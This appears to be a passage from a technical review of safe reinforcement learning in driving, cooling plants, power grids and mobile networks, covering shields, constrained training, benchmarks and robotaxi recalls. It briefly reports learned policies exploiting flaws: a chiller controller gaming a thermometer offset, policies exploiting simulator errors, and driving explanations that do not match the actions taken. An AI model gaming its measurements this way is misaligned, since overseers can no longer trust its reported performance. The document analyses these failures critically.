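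Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels about 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the gap must be about 83 metres. The table shows how the required gap changes with the assumed braking.

| Least braking by the rear car | Hardest braking by the front car | Safe distance | Time gap |
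|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 s |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 94 m | 3.1 s |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 53 m | 1.8 s |

The following distance halves if the rear car is assumed to brake harder, but the guarantee then fails if the car can't brake that hard. Suppose the distance is set at 42 metres on the assumption that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 18 m/s, or 65 kilometres per hour.

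Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than assumed. Allowing for unlimited braking would make following distances too long for normal traffic, so they want regulators to set reasonable values.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has its response time to react, then must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. With several vehicles nearby, the checker calculates the highest acceleration each one allows and applies the lowest of these limits. The full model also covers lane changes, right of way and places with limited visibility.

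*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked proof that the rules for speed and following distance prevent collisions within the model. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, compared controllers using RSS with human drivers in safety-critical events and found that RSS reduced the severity of at least 80 per cent of them. Modified versions of the rules allowed higher speeds and shorter gaps than the originals. But the study paired RSS with a standard car-following model and a predictive controller, so the results don't show how well RSS works with a learned policy.

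*Reliable safety decision-making for autonomous vehicles* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents safety assurance RL (SARL), which Imrie and colleagues describe as deep RL with a formal safety layer based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). SARL depends on the same braking assumptions as any other use of RSS.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A neural network produces an action for any input, even one unlike its training data. A separate detector can detect such inputs and call the fallback. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) uses an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose estimates of Q(s, a) tend to agree in familiar states and differ in unfamiliar ones. A simple detector selects the action with the highest average estimate if the variance is below a threshold,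 and otherwise calls a backup policy.

Networks can also disagree for harmless reasons. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing on the right, some networks may choose left and others right, even after plenty of training. Eilers and colleagues therefore measure how much the networks' chosen actions differ, then subtract the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. They tested the method on simplified grid maps, which are much simpler than real traffic.

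The networks in an ensemble can also all choose the same wrong action. If none of them was trained on ice and an icy road looks merely wet, they may all classify the situation as familiar. Detecting this requires comparing the car's predicted response with its actual one, such as its deceleration after a brake command. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model to make a similar comparison with simulated driving.

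Detection must also come early enough for the vehicle to respond. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop, so a warning 50 metres before an obstacle is too late. A more sensitive detector gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms. At ten checks per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces 36 alarms an hour, and an emergency stop after each would be dangerous.

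A staged response therefore makes sense. After a brief alarm, a car can slow down and leave a longer gap, which gives it more time to gather information. If the alarm persists, it can look for a safe place to stop. A cooling plant can return to its fixed rules, and data-centre operators may override the policy themselves. The fallback should not depend on the component that caused the alarm. Regulations may impose further requirements on the fallback.

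### Whether the policy still needs safety evidence

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof works for almost any learning algorithm, so a shielded policy may not need safety evidence of its own. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) offers some support for this. In a simulated crossing task, a car that chose randomly among the actions its checker allowed had no collisions in 10,000 runs. Collisions were still possible, because the checker guaranteed safety with a probability of only 0.9999. If the true collision rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no collisions in that many runs would be 37 per cent.

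The checker needs correct information about the vehicle's surroundings. If a sensor places another vehicle 50 metres ahead when it is 35 metres away, a checker that requires a 42-metre gap will wrongly approve the distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent sensing systems, but conditions such as heavy rain may impair all of them. Another approach accounts for sensor uncertainty. AIhub's *IJCAI2023 distinguished paper safe reinforcement learning via probabilistic logic shields* (2023) argues that a car should brake harder when it is 90 per cent certain of an obstacle than when it is 10 per cent certain. This helps only if those percentages are reliable, and it can't help with a pedestrian whom the sensors miss completely.

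A safe action must also be available. Braking is a poor fallback for a car halfway across a railway crossing, so the shield should keep the car from entering unless it can clear the tracks. The shield also needs a valid model. If engineers use the same simulator to build the shield and train the policy, a single error in the simulator can cause the policy to choose a dangerous action and the shield to allow it.

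Even correct overrides can cause problems if they are frequent. Suppose a policy tends to follow the car ahead at 30 metres but RSS requires 42 metres. Each time the policy closes the gap, RSS forces the car to brake at 6 m/s² or harder, which is uncomfortable for passengers and risky for traffic behind. The overrides also put the policy in situations that may not have been in its training. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how adding a filter to a controller that always reaches its target can leave the system stuck, circling endlessly or moving ever farther from the target.

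Training with the shield in place is a good reply to this objection, because the policy learns how its actions turn out after any override and can adapt to the shield. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) uses a safety controller in this way to train a car to cross a simulated intersection. The reward also becomes easier to design. In the 2019 crossing experiments, the unshielded car stayed put when the collision penalty was 5, and crossed but didn't meet the safety objective when it was 1.5. With the checker in place, the reward only had to encourage efficiency.

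In *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue that learning with shields and similar mechanisms tends to sacrifice a lot of performance for safety. They instead build a repelling force into the policy, which grows as the vehicle approaches a limit, and they tested it on two real vehicles. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' results suggest that shielding can reduce performance only slightly when the shield has plenty of data, but those results come only from small simulated problems.

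Training with a shield doesn't correct a faulty sensor or a wrong model, and it can make the policy depend on the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a policy when the shield replaces its action. One penalises the unsafe proposal, which doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. The other assigns the unsafe proposal the reward earned by the safe replacement, so training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. In both cases, the shield has to remain active after training. Engineers therefore need to test how often the policy relies on the shield and what the car does if the shield fails.

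## Reinforcement learning in automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active. It has to detect other road users, predict their movements and choose a path. In the studies below, RL mostly trains the part that chooses the path. An alternative is imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human driving. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, call imitation the dominant way to train networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path.

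Logs of human driving contain few dangerous situations because people usually avoid them. A policy trained to imitate these logs can also make a small steering error that puts the car in a position no recorded driver was in. Its next action there is likely to be worse, so the errors build up. RL trains a policy on the consequences of its own actions, and developers use it either to correct an imitation policy or to train a policy without human examples.

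### Refining a policy learned from human driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published an early large-scale example of the first approach. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

expected discounted reward + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions,

where λ is a fixed weight. The second term dominates in ordinary traffic, for which there are many examples. In unusual situations the policy relies mainly on the reward.

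The reward has only two terms. One falls from 0 to −1 as the gap to the nearest vehicle shrinks from one metre to zero. The other falls from 0 to −2 as the car moves from one metre inside the road edge to one metre outside it. The penalty per step is therefore twice as large for being a metre off the road as for touching another vehicle, and it does not depend on impact speed. The discount factor is 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, matching the rate of the recordings, its effective horizon is about 0.8 seconds, and a collision two seconds away counts about 8 per cent as much as one now.

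The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A separate network ranked segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows the percentage of test segments with at least one collision or departure from the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
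|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of single actions | 5.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 98% |
| Imitation of whole simulated runs | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 97% |
| RL only | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 88% |

In the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method. Across all segments, it failed no less often and travelled a shorter distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little effect on safety.

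These percentages come from simulation. A failure in 2.8 per cent of 10-second segments would mean about ten an hour, but the percentages do not predict failures on the road, partly because the other vehicles replay their recorded journeys and cannot react. In 15 of the 40 combined-policy failures that Lu and colleagues classified, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had left the recorded path. The reward contains no traffic rules, so the policy can learn them only from the human examples.

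### Self-play without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a neural network to drive without human examples. The network controls up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at once in their simulator, Gigaflow. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The agents are rewarded for reaching destinations and keeping to their lanes, and penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random between agents, as they do in the Tartu simulator, which Sisask and colleagues later built on the same plan.

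Most simulated driving is uneventful, and the network learns little from it. The training algorithm therefore discards up to 80 per cent of its samples, keeping those in which an action turned out much better or worse than the network predicted.

The finished policy beat the previous best results on three simulated benchmarks without training on any of them. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on real recordings. On nuPlan the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could not have avoided any of them. Nine came from sensor noise or from scenes that began in an invalid state. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they considered five of these avoidable and the policy's fault. They assessed their own system, but they also published videos of every reported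 infraction.

In the best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Every vehicle in that test ran the same policy, with reward weights that favoured safety and less random variation in the dynamics than in training. The Waymax test had five collisions in scenes that each cover less than 100 metres and together total under 4,410 kilometres, which is at least one collision per 880 kilometres. Neither figure estimates performance on real roads, since some of the Waymax vehicles behave strangely and the scenes are not a sample of ordinary trips. But the two differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a distance between incidents means little without a description of how the other vehicles drive.

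A driving policy can also score highly on a benchmark that leaves out a safety rule. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle. The nuPlan score has no penalty for running a red light and strongly rewards progress, so running one can raise the score.

Sisask and colleagues did not reproduce Gigaflow's scores. The model they studied more closely scored between 17 and 29 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow, although it collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules.

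The policy's reward penalised collisions but not breaches of the stop-sign rule, and in the violations studied, the car usually yielded when another road user had priority but did not stop as the rule requires. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers set no penalty for driving past either. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched in CARLA, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24 per cent it yielded but stopped before or after the line, and in the remaining 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

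The same study provides evidence for domain randomisation. Policies trained without randomising the cars' steering and acceleration response steered too much or too little in CARLA and made almost no progress.

Self-play has another weakness on real roads, where the other drivers are people. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to deployment, because people may not be able to anticipate a policy that only maximises reward. It adds a reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, also add a small amount of human driving data to self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such an imitation term can tie a policy to the situations in the driving logs. It also criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and for giving all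 road users the same kind of dynamics, so that a simulated pedestrian moves like a small vehicle. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics, rewards and goals.

### From exact positions to camera images

Gigaflow gives each agent the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors can supply such information. Running RL on camera images would remove this difference, but image networks are large, and RL needs billions of steps. Rowe and colleagues therefore use RL only for a small teacher network:

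1. The teacher learns by self-play from exact positions.
2. A larger student network drives all the cars in a simulator that draws traffic as plain boxes and lines. For each situation the student gets into, the teacher supplies the path it would take, and the student learns to copy it.
3. The researchers retrain the student's vision component on pairs of simulated and real images, leaving its planning component unchanged.

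In the second step, unlike in ordinary imitation, the student practises recovering from its own mistakes. The researchers tested the resulting network in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, where its average driving score was 38.5, compared with 38.1 for the best version of the same network trained on human paths. In the most difficult scenes it scored 21.6, while a network trained on human paths scored 32.5, so self-play did not remove the weakness in extreme situations.

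A safety argument would have to include tests of the student itself. Even if engineers showed that the teacher met a collision limit, the student could still exceed it by copying a path badly or by missing a cyclist whom the teacher's exact data included.

Another way to obtain realistic experience is to learn the simulator from recorded driving. The learned simulator, called a world model, is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and the policy trains on its predictions. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, whose lane-centre reward came up earlier, uses this method. Engineers then don't have to model every vehicle and street by hand. But the predictions are least reliable for actions that human drivers rarely take, such as steering towards oncoming traffic. The policy will try such actions during training, and it can exploit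 a wrong prediction as it can any other simulator error.

World models can be used for planning at run time as well as for training. Mondaq (2026), a publisher of law firms' commentary, describes one from the Chinese car maker Xpeng that simulates future traffic before the vehicle makes a decision. Such planning can improve the choice of action whether or not the policy was trained with RL.

### Models that reason before acting

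Some recent driving models generate a short written explanation before they plan a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, generates reasons for a manoeuvre, and then plans about six seconds of driving. Nvidia trains it first on human driving and on 700,000 video segments with written reasons, and last with RL, in a stage called post-training.

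For each scene, the model generates several explanations and paths. The algorithm scores them and makes those that beat the group's average more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The score has three parts:

- **Reasoning.** Another AI model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference.
- **Agreement.** The path earns 1 if its steering and speed changes match the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
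- **Path quality.** The path loses points for a collision, for jerky motion and for distance from the human driver's path.

Nvidia added these parts one at a time to a small version of the model, which makes it possible to see what each one does.

| Rewards used | Close encounters | Average distance from the human path | Reasoning grade | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 6.9% | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 |
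| Reasoning | 5.8% | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning and agreement | 6.2% | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 3.7% | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 |

The path-quality reward, which includes the collision penalty, reduced close encounters by 40 per cent relative to the row above it. In the second row, where RL rewarded only the reasoning, the grades rose sharply but the paths matched the explanations less often. Even with all three rewards, about one explanation in six failed the agreement check. Some of these failures may come from the simple rules used to compare text with motion, but an investigator still could not rely on the text as a record of why the car acted.

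The headline safety result is weaker than these figures. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters in closed-loop simulation, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next. The rate fell from 4 to 3 per cent across 75 scenes, or from about three scenes to two, with margins of error of 3 and 2 percentage points. The comparison is also between the full model and one that does not reason, so it does not isolate the effect of RL. The fall in departures from the road, from 17 to 11 per cent, is more convincing.

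Nvidia also tested the model on city streets. The model produced each plan in 99 milliseconds, fast enough for ten decisions a second. The road test shows that a model with RL post-training can control a real car in traffic, but not how often the model fails.

### Experiments with explicit limits

All the training methods above penalize collisions in the reward, but none sets a limit on them. Lu and colleagues suggest explicit safety constraints as future work.

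Experiments that do use explicit limits are much smaller. The lane-change and intersection examples discussed so far rely on run-time checks rather than a cost budget. Robust constrained training has been used in settings closer to motor racing. The two race cars described earlier, one simulated and one remote-controlled, did not have to merge into human traffic.

Zhang and colleagues' two physical vehicles, one of which steers like an ordinary car, had a more familiar task. They had to follow a path without hitting obstacles. Around an obstacle with centre c and radius r, both of which may change over time, the vehicle's position x must satisfy

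r − ‖x − c‖ ≤ 0

at every step. This is a limit on each moment rather than on an average. To enforce it, the researchers use the barrier function

B(x) = −ln(‖x − c‖ − r),

which rises without limit as the remaining gap shrinks to zero. Its slope is 1 divided by the gap, so it is 0.5 at two metres and 10 at ten centimetres.

Adding B to the cost is a common approach, but a controller acts at intervals. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second with steps of 0.1 seconds can cross most of the steep region in one step, and the sudden jump in cost can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore also put the slope of the barrier directly into the action:

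action = learned action + ρ × (slope of the barrier for control limits) + K × (slope of the barrier for position limits).

Training adjusts ρ and K as well as the learned action. The algorithm also predicts several steps ahead, so it can respond to an obstacle before the vehicle reaches it. Zhang and colleagues report that policies trained in simulation transferred well to the vehicles, and prove that the method tolerates disturbances under certain conditions. But the proof assumes a smooth model of the vehicle. The algorithm also replaces the barrier with a finite function very close to the boundary, so crossing the boundary no longer carries an infinite penalty.

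None of the developers' papers discussed here documents a policy that was trained with a cost budget, whether for a single simulator or for a whole uncertainty set, and then deployed on public roads. Such deployments may still exist, because a company can use a training method without publishing it.

A collision budget strict enough for public roads would be difficult to train on. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million kilometres an hour, so if the budget allowed one crash per million kilometres, a policy exactly at the limit would crash about seven times in an hour of training. The crash rate estimated from that hour would typically be wrong by more than a third. On a slower simulator, most batches would contain no crashes and the multiplier would keep falling. Engineers could instead limit something more common that precedes crashes, such as following too closely, but they would need evidence that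 it predicts crashes.

### What a collision cost misses

Robotaxi incidents reported in 2026 show that safe driving requires more than avoiding collisions. In describing the defects, the regulator did not attribute them to RL or say how the developers trained their software, so the incidents are evidence about requirements, not about a training method.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because the cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) lists one such event near Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: failing to recognise the zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other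 freeway hazards".

**School buses.** Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm, according to an earlier recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Stillman's July 2026 Bloomberg article, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, still listed school buses among the problems for which Waymo faced scrutiny.

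On 8 July, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about what it called "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. According to Mondaq, the letter described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It did not name any company.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo cars on faster roads might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they might be unable to cross.

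A cost of 1 per collision can stay at zero in all four cases. The table suggests costs that would register the behaviour.

| Behaviour | When the collision cost is zero | A more suitable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through a closed construction zone | The car misses every worker and machine | Time spent in the closed area, weighted by speed |
| Driving past a school bus that is still signalling | No child steps into the road | 1 each time the car moves off too early |
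| Blocking an ambulance | The car is standing still | Seconds of delay to the ambulance |
| Entering a flooded lane | There is nothing to hit | 1 for entering water of unknown depth |

Responsibility-sensitive safety would not fill most of these gaps either, because its rules aim to prevent collisions.

A new cost helps only if the simulator contains the hazard and the policy can perceive it. The Tartu policy would not meet the second condition. Its developers leave out the class of each object because the detectors on their real car do not distinguish between classes, so the policy receives only size, position and motion. It could not distinguish a school bus from a city bus or detect whether the stop arm was out. With a school-bus cost, it could at best learn to be cautious around every large vehicle. Training can sometimes improve recognition. Nvidia gives an example in which the model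 overlooked construction barriers before RL post-training and steered around them afterwards, but a selected example does not show how often the model recognises such barriers.

A temporal-logic shield can enforce rules that contain "until", so it would suit the school-bus requirement that the car remain stopped until the lights are off and the stop arm is back. The shield would work only if the car detected both signals correctly.

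Even separate budgets would not resolve every conflict between requirements. If a car must either hit debris or cross a line of cones, no action satisfies both rules, and someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

Twelve of the 13 construction-zone incidents happened on two days. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. Such a cluster would barely change an expected cost averaged over all trips, even though several cars might endanger the same road crew in one night. A limit on the number of failures per closure, or a rule that stops the rest of the fleet from using a road after the first failure, would address this risk more directly.

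Waymo first responded to the floods by restricting when and where its cars could drive. NHTSA (2026) records that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, before it had a permanent remedy. Stillman reports that it suspended freeway trips after the construction-zone incidents. The recall listing *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) gives 16 June as the start of a software update. Narrowing the operational design domain works quickly and needs no retraining, but it depends on someone noticing that conditions have changed, and a lane can flood after a trip has begun.

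## Reinforcement learning in grids, cooling plants, networks and fleets

Explicit limits are easier to find in resource management than in driving. Equipment already has ratings in degrees, litres per second or megawatts, so engineers can often take a limit from a data sheet instead of deciding how many collisions are acceptable. Many of these systems also act more slowly than a car and have a conventional controller that can take over. But a mistake can spread through a network or leave one group of users with worse service, and an average over the whole system may not show either problem.

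### Cooling plants

Luo and colleagues tested their chiller controller live for three months at each of two occupied sites, a university campus and the complex that contained the clinic. The controller had to respect 83 limits, which the researchers worked out with the facility managers and Trane, which supplied the building management system. Fifty-nine applied to the controller's own commands. At one site, for example, each chiller's target water temperature had to stay between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). The controller could guarantee these limits because software can check them before sending a command. The other 24, such as a maximum water temperature of 45°F, applied to later sensor readings. Weather and demand also affect these readings, so nobody could guarantee that they would stay within the limits, and the researchers accepted a small amount of violation.

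Every five minutes, the controller works through four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on commands.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use of each combination, and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach.
3. Discard any combination that might break a limit. For an upper limit, the test is whether the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks exceeds it.
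4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 per cent of cases, pick a promising but less certain combination instead.

Suppose the networks predict a peak water temperature of 44°F on average. The combination meets the 45°F limit if the standard deviation is 0.5°F but fails if it is 1.5°F. At 288 decisions a day, the 5 per cent rule means about 14 experiments a day on the live plant.

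The filter works only if the predictions depend on the action, and at first they often didn't. The fixed rules that previously ran the plant had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict from the weather and the load alone. Their average error was low, but they would have predicted nearly the same temperature for every combination of settings, so the filter couldn't have distinguished safe settings from unsafe ones. The researchers found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then relied on these tests more than the average error to decide whether to install a new model. They also trained only on data from the new controller's operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules.

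The predictions cover only the next 15 minutes, or three decisions. That is too short for deciding when to switch chillers on or off, which is allowed at most once every two hours. The researchers therefore wrote rules for that decision instead of leaving it to the networks.

With such a short horizon, it is debatable how much the method differs from predictive control, which uses a model to compare possible plans and carries out the best one. The same question applies to the system that cools Google's data centres. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, describe that system as using a similar RL algorithm, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that it isn't predictive control. For safety, the label matters less than the fact that the building controller retrains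 daily on the results of its own actions, so any version that engineers examine is replaced within a day.

In the live tests, the learned controller and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned the old rules beforehand, so savings might be larger at an average plant. The controller saved least in hot weather with high loads, when the equipment was near capacity and there was little to optimise. Neither test covered a full year.

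The learned controller kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and others conflicted, leaving no allowed action. Facility managers can easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every limit in advance in mathematical form. Trane and the researchers relaxed several limits during the project, which was reasonable where a limit was wrong. But the violation rate is hard to interpret as evidence of safety, because the limits changed along with the controller.

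The plant's operators could override the controller. The building management system did not apply the controller's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch, and either Trane or the researchers could turn the controller off if they disliked what it was doing. Control also returned to the old rules automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. After a manual shutdown, only Trane could switch it back on.

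An override of this kind depends on correct readings. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the plant's master thermometer, which determined whether the water met the 45°F limit. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the master thermometer showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is if the master thermometer is right. If that thermometer reads 2°F low, the water is at 47°F, and neither the controller nor the automatic handover will detect the violation.

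Experiments on simulated plants avoid such problems and can show larger savings. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reports a 22 per cent improvement over the controller built into EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. Luo and colleagues used a different baseline, so the figure doesn't show that this method was better than theirs.

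### Power grids

The operator of a transmission grid has to keep supply equal to demand without overloading any line. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of simulated tasks for testing RL on this problem. The team includes staff of three grid operators, RTE in France, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. They built the tasks on RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, which the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions had also used. Competitors had used different inputs and small, hand-picked sets of actions, which made their methods hard to compare.

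Each run lasts a month, in steps of five minutes. The policy reads the output of every generator, the demand at every load, and the capacity and status of every line. It has two ways to relieve an overloaded line. Redispatch changes how much power the generators produce, which costs money because plants must depart from their schedules. Topology control changes how lines, generators and loads connect inside a substation. This costs almost nothing, since it only involves remote switches, but there are a great many possibilities. A substation with two internal connection points, L lines, G generators and D loads has

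2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1

possible rearrangements. With four lines, two generators and one load, this is 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. A single substation in the larger simulated grids can have more than 65,000. No practical method finds the best arrangement of a whole grid, so human operators rely on past practice.

The reward is a weighted sum of terms for keeping the grid running, spare capacity on the lines, and low costs. Separate versions of the tasks each add one of two limits. The first is a hard limit with a budget of zero, because the grid must never fail to meet demand or split into disconnected islands. The second limits the total number of line overloads and automatic disconnections over the month.

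Overloads matter because they can spread. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it to prevent damage, and its power moves to other lines. Suppose three identical lines rated at 100 megawatts each carry 80. If one disconnects, the other two must carry 120 each, and they disconnect too unless the policy relieves them. The second limit counts every overloaded line equally, whether the neighbouring lines are half empty or nearly full. Counting an overload more heavily when the neighbouring lines have less spare capacity would reflect the danger better.

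The table shows how much of the month a simulated grid kept running when PPO, a common RL algorithm, controlled its topology with the smallest set of actions. The idle rule makes the policy do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. The recovery rule returns the grid to its original arrangement during these quiet periods, one substation at a time.

| Simulated grid | RL alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
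|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

A simple rule borrowed from human operators improved survival in every case, but on the larger grids even the best of these controllers lasted less than nine days on average. The researchers capped training at 48 hours, so longer training might help.

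Adding limits made performance worse when Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the smallest grid, once with each limit. The constrained versions controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded the limits, and caused more severe overloads than the versions with no limit. The researchers suspect that the constrained problem is harder to optimise. The zero budget may partly explain the first case. The multiplier falls only when the measured cost is below budget, and no cost can be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall after an early failure raises it. This doesn't explain the poor result for the overload limit, whose budget is above zero.

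The simulated grids are also easier than real ones, whose operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. The largest simulated grid has 186 lines and 62 generators, so an operator following the rule would have to consider 248 possible losses before approving a change. Random line failures test only some of these. The rule is a worst-case requirement, like the uncertainty sets of robust RL, but engineers can list every case it covers. Marchesini and colleagues suggest checking every failure or training against an opponent that picks the most harmful ones. They also note that real grids may have thousands of connection points and that their own demand data are synthetic.

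A five-minute cycle gives a human operator some time to examine a proposed switch but not enough to stop a cascade, so the check has to happen before the switch is made.

### Mobile networks

A mobile operator can divide one physical network into slices, each with its own share of radio bandwidth, data links and computing power. One slice might carry video and another control machines, and each customer's contract sets a minimum level of service. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) trained a separate RL policy for each slice to meet the contract with as few resources as possible.

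Every 15 minutes, the policy reads the time, recent traffic, signal quality, the load on the network, and how much of the day's cost budget it has used. It then sets ten values, including bandwidth, processor share and memory. The reward is minus the total resources used. The cost is the shortfall in service,

c = 1 − min(p/P, 1),

where P is the promised performance and p the actual performance. A video slice that promises 30 frames per second and delivers 20 has a cost of 0.33. The average cost over a day must be at most 0.05. There is also a hard limit, because the slices together can't use more than the network has. If they request too much, an internal price on the scarce resource rises until the requests fit.

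The policies learned on the running network, where a conventional RL agent with a fixed penalty broke the service limit more than 30 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues avoided most of these violations in three ways. They first trained each policy to imitate a rule-based controller, so that it started at a similar standard. They then used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty. Finally, they made the rules take over for the rest of the day if

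cost so far + μ + ησ ≥ 96 × 0.05 = 4.8.

Here μ is the predicted cost of running the rules until the end of the day, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and η sets the degree of caution. Suppose a slice has used 3.5 by early evening, μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.3. With η = 1 the sum is 4.7, and the learned policy continues. With η = 2 it is 5.0, and the rules take over. The test protects the budget only if the rules can still meet it, so the handover has to happen before the budget runs out. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues) proposes a similar arrangement for networked systems generally, with a simple policy known to be safe as the fallback.

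| Method | Resources used | Service violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 20.2% | 0% |
| OnRL, an earlier online RL method | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Rule-based controller | 52.2% | 0% |
| Optimisation with simple formulas | 59.0% | 3.1% |

These figures were measured after training. During training, OnSlicing's violation rate was 0.06 per cent. The tests used real radio equipment but not a commercial network. Three smartphones sat in a metal cage that blocked outside signals, and their traffic followed patterns recorded around Trento, Italy. The researchers compressed each 15-minute period into about five seconds, so the tests couldn't reveal problems that build up over several minutes.

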